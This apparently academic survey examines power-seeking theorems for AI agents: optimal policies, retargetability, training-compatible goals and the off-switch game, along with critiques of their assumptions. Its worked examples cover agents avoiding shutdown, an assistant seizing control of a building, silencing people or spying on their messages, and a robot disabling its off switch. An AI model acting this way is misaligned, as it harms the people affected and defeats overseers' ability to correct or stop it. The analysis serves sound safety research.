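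By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. This holds because each setting that favours A yields n settings that favour B, and the third condition prevents double counting. Therefore, at least n/(n+1) of the settings in every orbit favour B or are neutral.

The 2021 paper left open whether several swaps guarantee a larger majority than one. The factor n shows that they do. If the options available after going right contain 500 copies of those available after going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left.

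Turner and Tadepalli show that many ways of choosing are retargetable. In the Pac-Man example, there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The table shows how many of these assignments make each result more likely.

| How the player chooses | Fruit | Equal | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
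| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A player that minimises utility stays alive as often as one that maximises it, because each has one favourite outcome, and two of the three outcomes require staying alive. Only the player that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing its parameter never changes what it does. More generally, the result covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that B contains n copies of A and the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged.

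The theorem doesn't require B to be the larger set. If the numerical procedure were reversed so that it chose a fruit only when the number was 1, it would be retargetable from the fruits to the ghost. Most settings would then kill the player, even though the player survives in more of the outcomes. The number of outcomes matters only because many goal-directed procedures are easier to redirect towards the larger set.

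### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for AI agents because rewards are rare. They ask whether an agent would leave the first room.

Suppose the agent's reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if it leaves the room, because it can reach other rooms and end up with different scores and collections of items. If leaving made 1,000 times as many screens possible as staying, then for an agent that can plan perfectly, leaving would be at least as good as staying under at least 1,000 of every 1,001 permutations of a reward function.

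The result depends on whether the parameter rewards actions or final screens. The player has five actions at the start, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If the agent considers only the reward for its first action, one of the other four is best for at least four times as many reward functions as climbing down. If climbing down is the only way to avoid immediate death, this agent will usually die, while an agent that chooses by the final screen will usually climb down. Both agents are retargetable, but only the second tends to preserve its options, because it considers distant consequences.

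A learning algorithm must also be able to discover those consequences. Turner and Tadepalli consider algorithms that train an agent with a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch or amulet it holds at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can get the agent to leave.

Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and every item has a different positive reward. The first room contains only a key. If the trained agent stays there, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their rewards would make the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much more effectively, to be even easier to redirect.

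Turner and Tadepalli conjecture from such cases that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. Sufficiently good methods would produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function. The analysis of the game is partly informal, and the step from it to advanced AI is speculation. They also note that the results are no cause for concern if an AI's goals match human interests. For example, people would want a map-making robot to avoid deactivation.

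### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose rewards at random, and the goal an agent learns may differ from the reward they chose. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for both. They assume that an agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function, and ask what the agent would do in a situation it did not encounter in training.

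"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training. For example, in the game CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. The set therefore includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. In earlier experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained this way ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran to the end.

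Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent's goal is a uniformly random member of this set. The agent arrives in a new state where one action will certainly shut it down and the others let it continue. All rewards are non-negative. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner's models an agent in a terminal state collects that state's reward at every step.

Suppose the agent could instead go to another new state and keep returning to it. Let V be the agent's discounted number of visits to that state, with a visit on the next step counting as 1. If shutdown is optimal, the reward for shutdown must be at least V times the reward for the other state. If V is above 1, swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worse than continuing, because the agent can now collect the larger reward V times or the smaller one once.

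Each state with V above 1 provides a different swap. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that if there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals, apart from ties, so 99 states are enough for at least 99%. The number of such states grows with the agent's patience. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, V is above 1 for journeys of up to 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

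Several of the assumptions are restrictive, and negative rewards can reverse the result. If the agent loses one point for every step in any state, it loses only one point by shutting down but keeps losing points if it continues. It should therefore accept shutdown, and swapping the penalties between states wouldn't change that because they are all equal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training and can't get from the new state to any state it did visit. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that people regularly switched off during training, or one that could avoid shutdown and return to familiar work.

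The swapped goals must also be consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that they are, because the swaps affect only states that the agent never visited. The argument holds if the agent could not have reached those states during training. But if it could have reached one and didn't, its training behaviour would not be optimal for a goal that places a very large reward there.

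*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile this behaviour is. It models shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave.

Even an agent that avoids shutdown may not try to take power from people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that Turner and colleagues made their conjecture about gathering resources "without extended argument".

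### What the theorems imply about trained systems

Turner has become more cautious about applying the theorems to trained systems. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely to mean a trained agent's goals, and they repeat the warning that such an agent need not pursue reward.

Turner later wrote that the 2021 paper strongly encourages the mistake of assuming that trained agents pursue reward, and that the 2022 paper does so less. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He is more hopeful about the retargetability results, which he thinks could apply to realistic agents that make choices based on outcomes they care about.

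Those results apply to training only if changing the reward function changes what the trained agent cares about. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that it would, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic rather than experimental, because it replaces the assumption that agents are optimal with an assumption about the goals they learn. According to the paper, researchers have measured power-seeking, meaning a tendency to move towards states that preserve options, in gridworld-sized reinforcement-learning environments. The paper leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

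## What the results assume about states, rewards and beliefs

Even without assuming that agents choose optimally, anyone who applies these results has to list the states, assign each one a reward and decide how to count the possible reward functions. Each of these steps can change which action looks more powerful.

### Splitting one state into many

David Thorstad tests the first step with a thought experiment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He takes the left/right environment, treats its terminal state as shutdown, and replaces that state with a region called Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move between any two states there in one step. Each of these states stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

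If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do after going left or right. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal compared with either alternative. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them.

In a simpler case, suppose a perfectly patient agent can either enter Dreamland or go to work, where it can settle in any of three states. If all the rewards are different and Dreamland has n states, entering Dreamland is best for n/(n+3) of the permutations. That is 25% when Dreamland is a single shutdown state, 50% when it has three states and 99% when it has 300.

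Thorstad presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then designers could easily make agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Alternatively, defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dreams are and value them all about equally. He has some sympathy for this answer, but defenders who give it must drop the counting argument. If 300 sheep-counting states deserve no more weight than one, the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence about whether agents will avoid it.

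Turner had already answered a related objection. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* reports an argument by a commenter called ofer that POWER depends on arbitrary design choices unless someone picks the reward distribution well. In *MDPs are not subjective*, another version of the same post, Turner replies that the MDP is determined by how the agent encodes its observations and actions, together with how the environment works, so the states aren't subjective. For example, we could check the claim that being caught by Pac-Man's red ghost corresponds to "5 googolplex" different states, and it is false. Turner agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

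This amounts to accepting the first half of Thorstad's dilemma. It settles which MDP describes a given machine, but not whether the machine's goals distinguish between all the states in that MDP. For example, if an engineer builds Dreamland, all of its states really exist, but the agent may still not care which sheep it counts.

For example, suppose Dreamland has five states and work has three, and the agent's reward function gives 1 to each work state and 0 to each dream. The agent should go to work. The orbit of this reward function has 56 members, one for each way of placing three 1s among eight states. Entering Dreamland is strictly better for ten of them, and the two choices are equally good for 45. Going to work is strictly better for only one, the reward function the agent actually has.

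If dreams have similar rewards, adding more of them makes little difference to how often entering Dreamland is best. Suppose all dreams share a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each adds its own bonus of at most 0.01. If the three work states have independent rewards drawn from the same uniform distribution, entering Dreamland is best at most 26% of the time, however many dreams there are.

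The agent must also be able to choose between the extra states. Suppose a robot that shuts down stays permanently in one of 1,000 equally likely states, depending on when the power fails. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is then worth almost exactly 1/2 on average. It is better than all three work states for only about one reward function in eight, compared with one in four when shutdown is a single state. So splitting a state can make it more or less attractive, depending on whether the agent controls which part it reaches.

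### Rewards for whole histories

So far, a reward has depended only on the agent's current state, but some goals depend on how the agent reached that state. Someone who was given a bicycle and someone who stole one may have the same possessions, but most people value the two histories differently.

An MDP can represent such goals if each state includes a record of everything that has happened. This greatly increases the number of states, and the result depends on what the record contains.

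Suppose an agent first chooses whether to stay on or shut down, then presses one of two buttons at each of nine more steps. If it is on, one button shows a red light and the other a green light. If it is off, the screen stays blank whichever button it presses. (Formally, an agent in a terminal state still picks an action at every step, but all its actions have the same effect.) The agent gets its reward at the end. The table assumes that every possibility has a different reward and counts permutations of those rewards.

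| What the reward may depend on | Possibilities if on | Possibilities if off | Share for which staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Everything on the screen | 512 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Everything on the screen and every button chosen | 512 | 512 | 50% |

The case for staying on is much stronger if reward depends on the record of everything the agent sees. If the record also includes choices that had no effect, the case disappears, because an agent that is off can produce as many different records as one that is on. If each of these complete records is rewarded independently, staying on and shutting down also lead to equal POWER.

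A detailed enough description of the physical world could have the same effect as the third row, which may seem artificial because nobody would want a robot to care which dead buttons it presses. If every action leaves some permanent trace, the present state records everything the agent has done, so rewards for states are already rewards for histories. If the agent also has the same number of distinguishable actions everywhere, independent random rewards give it no reason to prefer one action to another.

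Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) makes a similar distinction. In a "small world" decision, two different acts can lead to the same outcome, so the agent can't care which act it chose. In a "grand world" decision, every outcome includes the choice that led to it. Gallow prefers grand worlds for thinking about real machines, because an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to gather resources, and a model shouldn't rule that out. He points out that Turner and colleagues start with small worlds.

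One reply is that people would usually give a machine goals that concern a few features of the world and ignore most of its history. This is plausible for many tasks, and it would again give the machine reasons to stay on. But it is an assumption about which goals are likely, and counting permutations over all possible histories doesn't support it.

### Counting permuted values

Even if everyone agrees on the states, it is unclear why the number of permutations that favour an action should matter for predicting what an agent will do.

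Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these numbers gives an agent that prefers to rob her. The two sets of values are equally common in their orbit, but Thorstad denies that he could easily have had the second. He doubts he would have had it even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

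Adding more crimes makes no difference to his argument. Suppose he could also blackmail or murder the lady, at values of −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways of assigning the four values would then make helping her the best choice. With 99 possible crimes, the share would fall to 1%, but a decent person would be no more likely to want to hurt her.

The same objection applies to an agent that prefers to be shut down. Most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but that matters for prediction only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permutations. Thorstad points out that the theory does not model how agents acquire values or the environments that train them.

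*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier working paper, calls the same complaint "designer neutrality". People want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. A result that ignores those choices can show at most that designers should use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They say in a footnote that their definition of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only if we have no prior information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

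Thorstad's objection concerns the step from the theorems to predictions, and it doesn't show that any theorem is false. Turner and colleagues' only claim about that step is that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The size of the majority doesn't measure how hard it is to specify a reward function outside it. In an environment with a million states, a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else is one of a million in its orbit, yet it takes only one line to write down. Whether training would produce an agent with that goal is a separate question that requires evidence about training.

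Thorstad offers some evidence that training does better than a random shuffle. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a model can recognise what is wrong with a badly specified goal, but it is weaker evidence about how a system would act over a long task when nobody asks it directly whether a plan is acceptable.

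Retargetability doesn't establish how likely each result is either, because Turner and Tadepalli still count the settings that lead to it. Krakovna and Kramar come closer by counting only goals compatible with training, but they treat all those goals as equally likely.

The 2024 working paper also describes a "wise fool problem". According to Thorstad, the models' agents are clever enough to disempower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. This criticism is less convincing for the results about optimal policies. Those results don't depend on how an agent thinks, and they cover reward functions that penalise theft or deception, provided the states record these acts.

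### Random desires

Suppose that we nevertheless treat an agent's goals as random. Gallow asks how much this would tell us about the choices of a superintelligent agent he calls Sia. Sia gives each possible way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies her desires, and she maximises expected utility. His assumptions about the distribution of these numbers are:

- Every world has the same expected value.
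- Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- The values of different worlds are independent.

Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse (his Proposition 3). The difference in expected utility between the acts is the sum of each world's value multiplied by how much more likely that world is under A than under B. These differences in probability sum to zero, so subtracting the values' common average from each of them doesn't change this sum. Reversing the signs of all the resulting values then gives an equally likely set of desires and reverses Sia's preference.

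This doesn't contradict the power-seeking results, because it compares complete plans. In the candy example, a perfectly patient agent is equally likely to prefer *candy* or *chocolate*, and the same is true of *candy* and *hug*. But *candy* is the best of the three only a third of the time, so the agent should wait the other two thirds of the time.

Gallow accepts this kind of tendency. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, with many more prizes to come, she will probably wait. This is true whether she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it or predicts her own later choices and works backwards.

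A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow gives the example of an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Agents with random desires are more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing may lead to further choices.

The effect can be large. Suppose an agent that plays once and survives can then choose from a huge number of outcomes, all with independent uniform rewards. Surviving is worth almost 1, so playing is worth about 5/6 plus a sixth of the reward for being dead. The single safe outcome beats that with probability 1/12, so eleven in twelve such agents would play, even though death is no better or worse on average than any particular outcome of surviving.

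Gallow finds two other biases. If values follow the same bell curve in every world, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a fair coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. Averaging over many outcomes makes an act less likely to be the best or the worst. In his example with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. In any one-off grand world decision among three acts, each has at least a 25% chance.

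The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b*, but could first change her desires so that she would certainly choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever outcome she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets *a* with changed desires, which may be worth more or less to her than *a* without them. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better by her present desires with probability 2/3. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

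Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving one's own mind. An agent may even be less likely to choose to improve its mind, since doing so can make its later choices harder to predict. An act that opens up more choices may also leave more to chance. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said he did not know whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against chance would be stronger in one such case.

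People usually value similar outcomes similarly, so his assumption that the values are independent is a weakness. The table shows how this affects the candy example. It gives the probability that a perfectly patient agent should wait when the three rewards follow the same bell curve, and the rewards of *chocolate* and *hug* are correlated with each other but not with that of *candy*.

| Correlation between *chocolate* and *hug* | Probability that waiting is best |
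|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 55% |
| 1 | 50% |

At a correlation of 1, the two states are effectively one state, as in the second answer to the Dreamland problem. Correlation could also favor waiting. If *candy* and *chocolate* were similar and *hug* was different, waiting would be best more than two thirds of the time.

Gallow has asked critics of his assumptions to say which distribution he should use instead. Tarsney's partial defence of instrumental convergence drops independence but treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't allow some pairs to be more similar than others. Tarsney's result about strict inclusion could hold without that symmetry, because extra lotteries never make an agent worse off. In a grand world, though, two different acts never lead to the same outcomes, so neither can offer everything the other does.

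### Multiplying a reward function by ten

Rescaling a reward function changes its weight in POWER but not its best policy, so nobody can infer the correct scale from an optimal agent's behavior. Yet the choice of scale can determine which of two states has more POWER.

Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. The table gives the optimal value of states x and y under each, after subtracting the present reward and rescaling as in the definition of POWER.

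| | From x | From y |
|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second reward function | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| POWER | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Second reward function multiplied by 10 | 4 | 9 |
| New POWER | 2.5 | 4.7 |

State x has more POWER at first, but y has more after the multiplication. Any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the order. If the second reward function had a probability of only 1%, a multiplier of about 119 would still reverse it.

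Adding a constant to every reward, however, changes the POWER of all states by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Comparisons of POWER therefore require the reward functions to share a unit but not a zero point.

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same problem, which they call intertheoretic comparison. Someone might be unsure between a theory on which only happiness matters and one on which keeping promises also matters a great deal. To choose by expected moral value, the person must know how much a broken promise matters on the second theory compared with a lost hour of happiness on the first. The person can know how each theory ranks the options without knowing this. A theory that assigns very large values may also dominate the decision even if the person thinks it is almost certainly false.

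One proposal is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst option is the same for each. In the example, each reward function would then give 1 to its preferred state and 0 to the other, so x and y would tie. But the result can depend on which other states are available. Suppose a third state, z, is worth 0.4 under the first reward function and −0.1 under the second. After rescaling, x averages 0.75 and y averages 0.5, although the original values of x and y have not changed and neither reward function prefers z to x or y.

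Another proposal equalises the variance of each theory's values across all options. This uses more information than the best and worst cases, but someone still has to decide which options to include and how much weight to give each. If differences in variance reflect real differences in what is at stake, equalising them would also discard that information.

Of the three readings of D, the problem is hardest when D represents an agent's uncertainty about its own values, because the agent has to decide how much is at stake under each possible set of values before it learns which set is correct.

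The symmetry theorems are less sensitive to scale. Proposition 6.6 holds for every bounded reward distribution, including one made by multiplying some of the reward functions by 10. This rescaling may change which members of an orbit favour x, but the majority guaranteed by the proposition remains.

Some distributions allow a stronger conclusion. Suppose we draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, then rescale each reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. Rescaling treats all states alike, so the new distribution is still the only member of its orbit, and the state with more options still has at least as much POWER.

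### An agent with one set of beliefs

An agent that is uncertain about its values has a single reward distribution D, and the other distributions in D's orbit describe beliefs the agent doesn't hold.

Suppose an assistant can either wait for permission and then settle on project A or B, or seize control of the building and then settle on project A′, B′ or C′. A′ and B′ are the same projects as A and B, except that the assistant has seized control. Each of the three kinds of project is equally likely to be the right one. The right one is worth 1 per step, and the others are worth 0. Every candidate reward function also subtracts a penalty h from the reward of every state in which the assistant has seized control.

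Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the assistant learns the true reward function after its first move. If it waits for permission, it has POWER 2/3 and an expected reward of 0 at the reveal. If it seizes control, it can be sure of choosing the right project, but its POWER is 1−h and its expected reward is −h. Theorem 2.7 gives these scores:

- permission: 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.54
- control: −0.09h + 0.81(1−h) = 0.81 − 0.9h

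The assistant should wait for permission if h is above 0.3. The agreement that seizing control is bad affects both parts of the score, because the penalty lowers the expected reward at the reveal and every reward after it. If h is between 0.3 and 1/3, seizing control still leads to more POWER, but waiting is better because seizing control lowers the expected reward. If h is below 0.3, the assistant should seize control even though it regards doing so as bad, because the third project is worth more to it than the penalty.

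The symmetry theorems count the reward distributions for which one choice leads to at least as much POWER as another. The options after seizing control contain a copy of the options after getting permission, so by Proposition 6.6 seizing control leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. The assistant's own distribution, D, is an exception when h is 0.5. The proof pairs D with another distribution by swapping the rewards of the two starting points, of A and A′, and of B and B′.

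| | POWER after permission | POWER after seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's beliefs | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| After the swap | 0.167 | 0.833 |

An agent with the swapped beliefs would think it bad to work with permission, and would object to seizing control only if it then chose C′. In the orbit, these beliefs count as much as the assistant's own, just as the wish to rob the old lady counts as much as the wish to help her. Proposition 6.6 remains true, but it can't be used to predict what this assistant will do. Theorem 2.7 still applies because it uses the assistant's own D.

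Theorem 2.7 doesn't guarantee that the assistant's scruples will deter it from seizing control, since that also depends on which states are penalised. Suppose the candidate reward functions penalise only the moment of seizing control, and treat A′ and B′ like A and B afterwards. POWER leaves out the present state's reward, so the assistant has POWER 1 after seizing control, however large the penalty is. The expected reward includes the penalty only once, so the assistant should wait for permission only if h is above 3, or above 33 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent may therefore accept a serious wrong in exchange for a lasting benefit, unless its values include a continuing penalty for that wrong and its states record that it happened.

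The candidate reward functions may also differ in whether they penalize seizing control. Suppose the assistant gives probability p to reward functions with a lasting penalty of 0.5 and the rest to ones with no penalty, independently of which project is right. The penalty doesn't affect which project is best after the assistant has seized control, so only its average, 0.5p, matters. The assistant should wait for permission if p is above 60%.

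## What changes when people share the environment

POWER describes one agent in a fixed environment. If people live in that environment, the MDP has to treat them as part of it, and its transition probabilities have to include how they would react to each of the agent's actions. POWER then includes whatever the agent could achieve by persuading, paying or confining people, but not what those people could still achieve for themselves. An increase in the agent's POWER therefore doesn't show whether anyone else has lost any.

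Turner and colleagues made a conjecture about gathering resources, but acknowledged in their 2021 paper that they did not formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

### One agent's gain and another's loss

Tarsney points out that power, as he defines it, need not be rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have more without another having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but are so deferential that they would accept any other toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, because each could bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney leaves the formal question open, but he thinks power must become at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, since one person can then secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

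The example works because it measures what each friend could achieve given what the others would currently do. These amounts can add up to more than is available. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. One wins a prize if the coins match, and the other wins it if they don't. If both always show heads, the matching player wins every time, but the other could also win every time by switching to tails, so the amounts add up to two prizes. If both toss their coins instead, neither can win more than half the time, and the amounts add up to one prize.

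Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, tried to formalise the intuition that most agents will fight over resources once they are advanced enough. One difficulty is that an extra option can hurt an agent if its rivals respond to that option, although it never hurts a single agent in a fixed environment. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $5,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000. If they bargain as equals, they might settle on $7,500. If the buyer could prove that they were unable to pay more than $5,000, they would have fewer options but get the car for $2,500 less.

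### Two agents on a grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to a human and an AI acting in the same environment. They couldn't simply use each agent's optimal value, because the best policy for each depends on what the other does. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own, but there may be several equilibria with different values.

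The agents learn in a fixed order to avoid this problem. For each reward function, the human first learns an optimal policy while the AI acts at random, as if nobody had built it yet. The human's policy then stays fixed while the AI learns the best response to it. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies seem fixed by comparison.

If R_H and R_A are the two agents' reward functions, the human's POWER is

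POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

where V_H is the human's expected score when both agents follow the policies they have learned, and the average covers pairs of reward functions. The formula for the AI is the same with A in place of H. The AI's policy is optimal against the human's, but the human's is no longer optimal once the AI has learned. POWER_H therefore measures how well people would do with habits they formed before the AI arrived, not how well they could do after adapting to it.

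The researchers began with two agents on a three-by-three grid. Each agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay, and both can occupy the same cell. A state is a pair of positions, so there are 81 states, and each reward is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

When the agents always had identical reward functions, they had identical POWER in every state. The human had more POWER when the AI was in a position with many options. The human even had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because an AI with the same goal makes better use of a central position than a human whose policy is out of date.

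When the two reward functions were independent, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The researchers call this conflict between agents with unrelated goals "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

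To study cases in between, they gave the agents identical reward functions with probability β and independent ones otherwise, which makes β the correlation between their rewards. Each state's POWER is then β times its value for identical rewards plus (1−β) times its value for independent ones. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose from −0.5 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1, crossing zero at about β = 0.2. This threshold depends on how the rewards are mixed. A high correlation between rewards doesn't guarantee safety, because two reward functions can agree about nearly every state and still disagree about the one that gives the AI the most reward, which is where the AI will go.

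The result for independent goals also depends on how the researchers assigned rewards. Every pair of positions had its own random reward, so the human's reward depended on the AI's position as much as on the human's own. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation in POWER across the 81 states would have been exactly zero. The experiment therefore shows that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict when those goals depend on what the other agent controls, but it doesn't show how often real goals have that form.

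Harris and simonsdsuo then gave the agents independent reward functions in a maze with 31 cells, with and without a rule that they can't share a cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER across states.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Barring the agents from sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Under this rule, adjacent agents block each other's way and both lose POWER, so both benefit from keeping apart. In one example, the human stays in the same cell while the AI is either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, the human had more POWER with the AI in the corridor, where the AI had fewer options (0.680, compared with 0.653). Under the rule, the human had slightly more with the AI at the junction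 (0.651, compared with 0.640).

For patient agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze and the AI was close enough to trap the human there. The researchers noticed that this advantage appeared rather suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9, but they didn't publish the data. They describe their results as existence proofs, not a systematic study.

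Even a positive correlation wouldn't rule out conflict over particular things. Two friends building together in Minecraft may both benefit from most of what either does, but only one can mine a given block of gold.

### When people decide whether the agent learns

The people in an assistant's environment may also be its only source of information about its reward function. In the delayed specification game, the assistant learns its reward function at a random time that it can't influence. In practice, it could influence the timing by staying near people or avoiding them, or by maintaining or cutting off communication with them.

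Part of the theory survives this change. Let p(s) be the chance that someone reveals the reward function when a still uninformed assistant arrives in state s, and suppose this chance doesn't depend on which reward function is true. The assistant's expected score from s onwards, before it finds out whether the reveal comes there, is

U(s) = p(s) · V\*_D(s, γ) + (1−p(s)) · [R̄(s) + γ max over a of E[U(s′)]]

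where s′ is the state that follows action a. The part in square brackets is what an uninformed assistant can expect. It is never larger than V\*_D(s, γ), because an informed assistant could always act as if it were uninformed. A higher chance of a reveal in s therefore never makes s worse, and an assistant that solves this game has no reason to silence people for its own sake. It may still do so as a side effect of gaining something else.

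For example, suppose a patient assistant can stay in a corridor with five rooms or take over the whole building, which has 100 rooms. As before, the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the assistant stays in the corridor, people will tell it the rewards with probability 0.9.

| What the assistant does | POWER | Chance of learning the rewards in time | Expected reward per step |
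|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to five rooms | 0.833 | 0.9 | 0.800 |
| Takes over, and people stop telling it anything | 0.990 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Takes over, and people are half as likely to tell it | 0.990 | 0.45 | 0.721 |
| Takes over, and people are as likely to tell it as before | 0.990 | 0.9 | 0.941 |
| Takes over and finds out the rewards by spying | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 |

An assistant that maximised POWER would take over in every case. One that maximised its expected reward would keep to the corridor if taking over reduced the chance of learning to below about 61%. The last two rows show that this assistant has a reason to protect its source of information, but not the people themselves. If frightened people still answer its questions, or if it can find the answers in their private messages, it would maximise its expected reward by taking over the building.

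The equation also assumes that the timing of the reveal carries no information. People usually object sooner when something is going wrong, so an assistant can reasonably treat their silence as mild evidence that they approve. That inference fails if the assistant has cut the telephone line, and an assistant that overlooks this will become more confident that they approve the longer it hears nothing.

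In Turner and colleagues' own game, a correction only provides information, so their warning that an agent may resist correction doesn't apply. The warning does apply if the agent treats its current objective as final, or if people correct it by switching it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a robot that people can switch off. The robot is considering a plan but doesn't know U, the plan's value to a person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. It could also disable the switch, with the same result as carrying out the plan without asking.

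Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the plan's value and decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the robot proceeds only when the plan is good. In general, for a plan of value U, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and acting alone is worth the larger of E[U] and 0. As before, the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, so the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if the plan could turn out either good or bad.

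The switch is valuable only because the person knows something the robot doesn't, and POWER would not reflect that value. When we calculate POWER, we assume that the robot will know its reward function. A robot that knew the plan was bad would switch itself off without anyone's help, so disabling the switch would not reduce its POWER.

That value falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 1. The table shows how much the robot gains by waiting instead of carrying out the plan.

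| Standard deviation of U | Probability that the plan is bad | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

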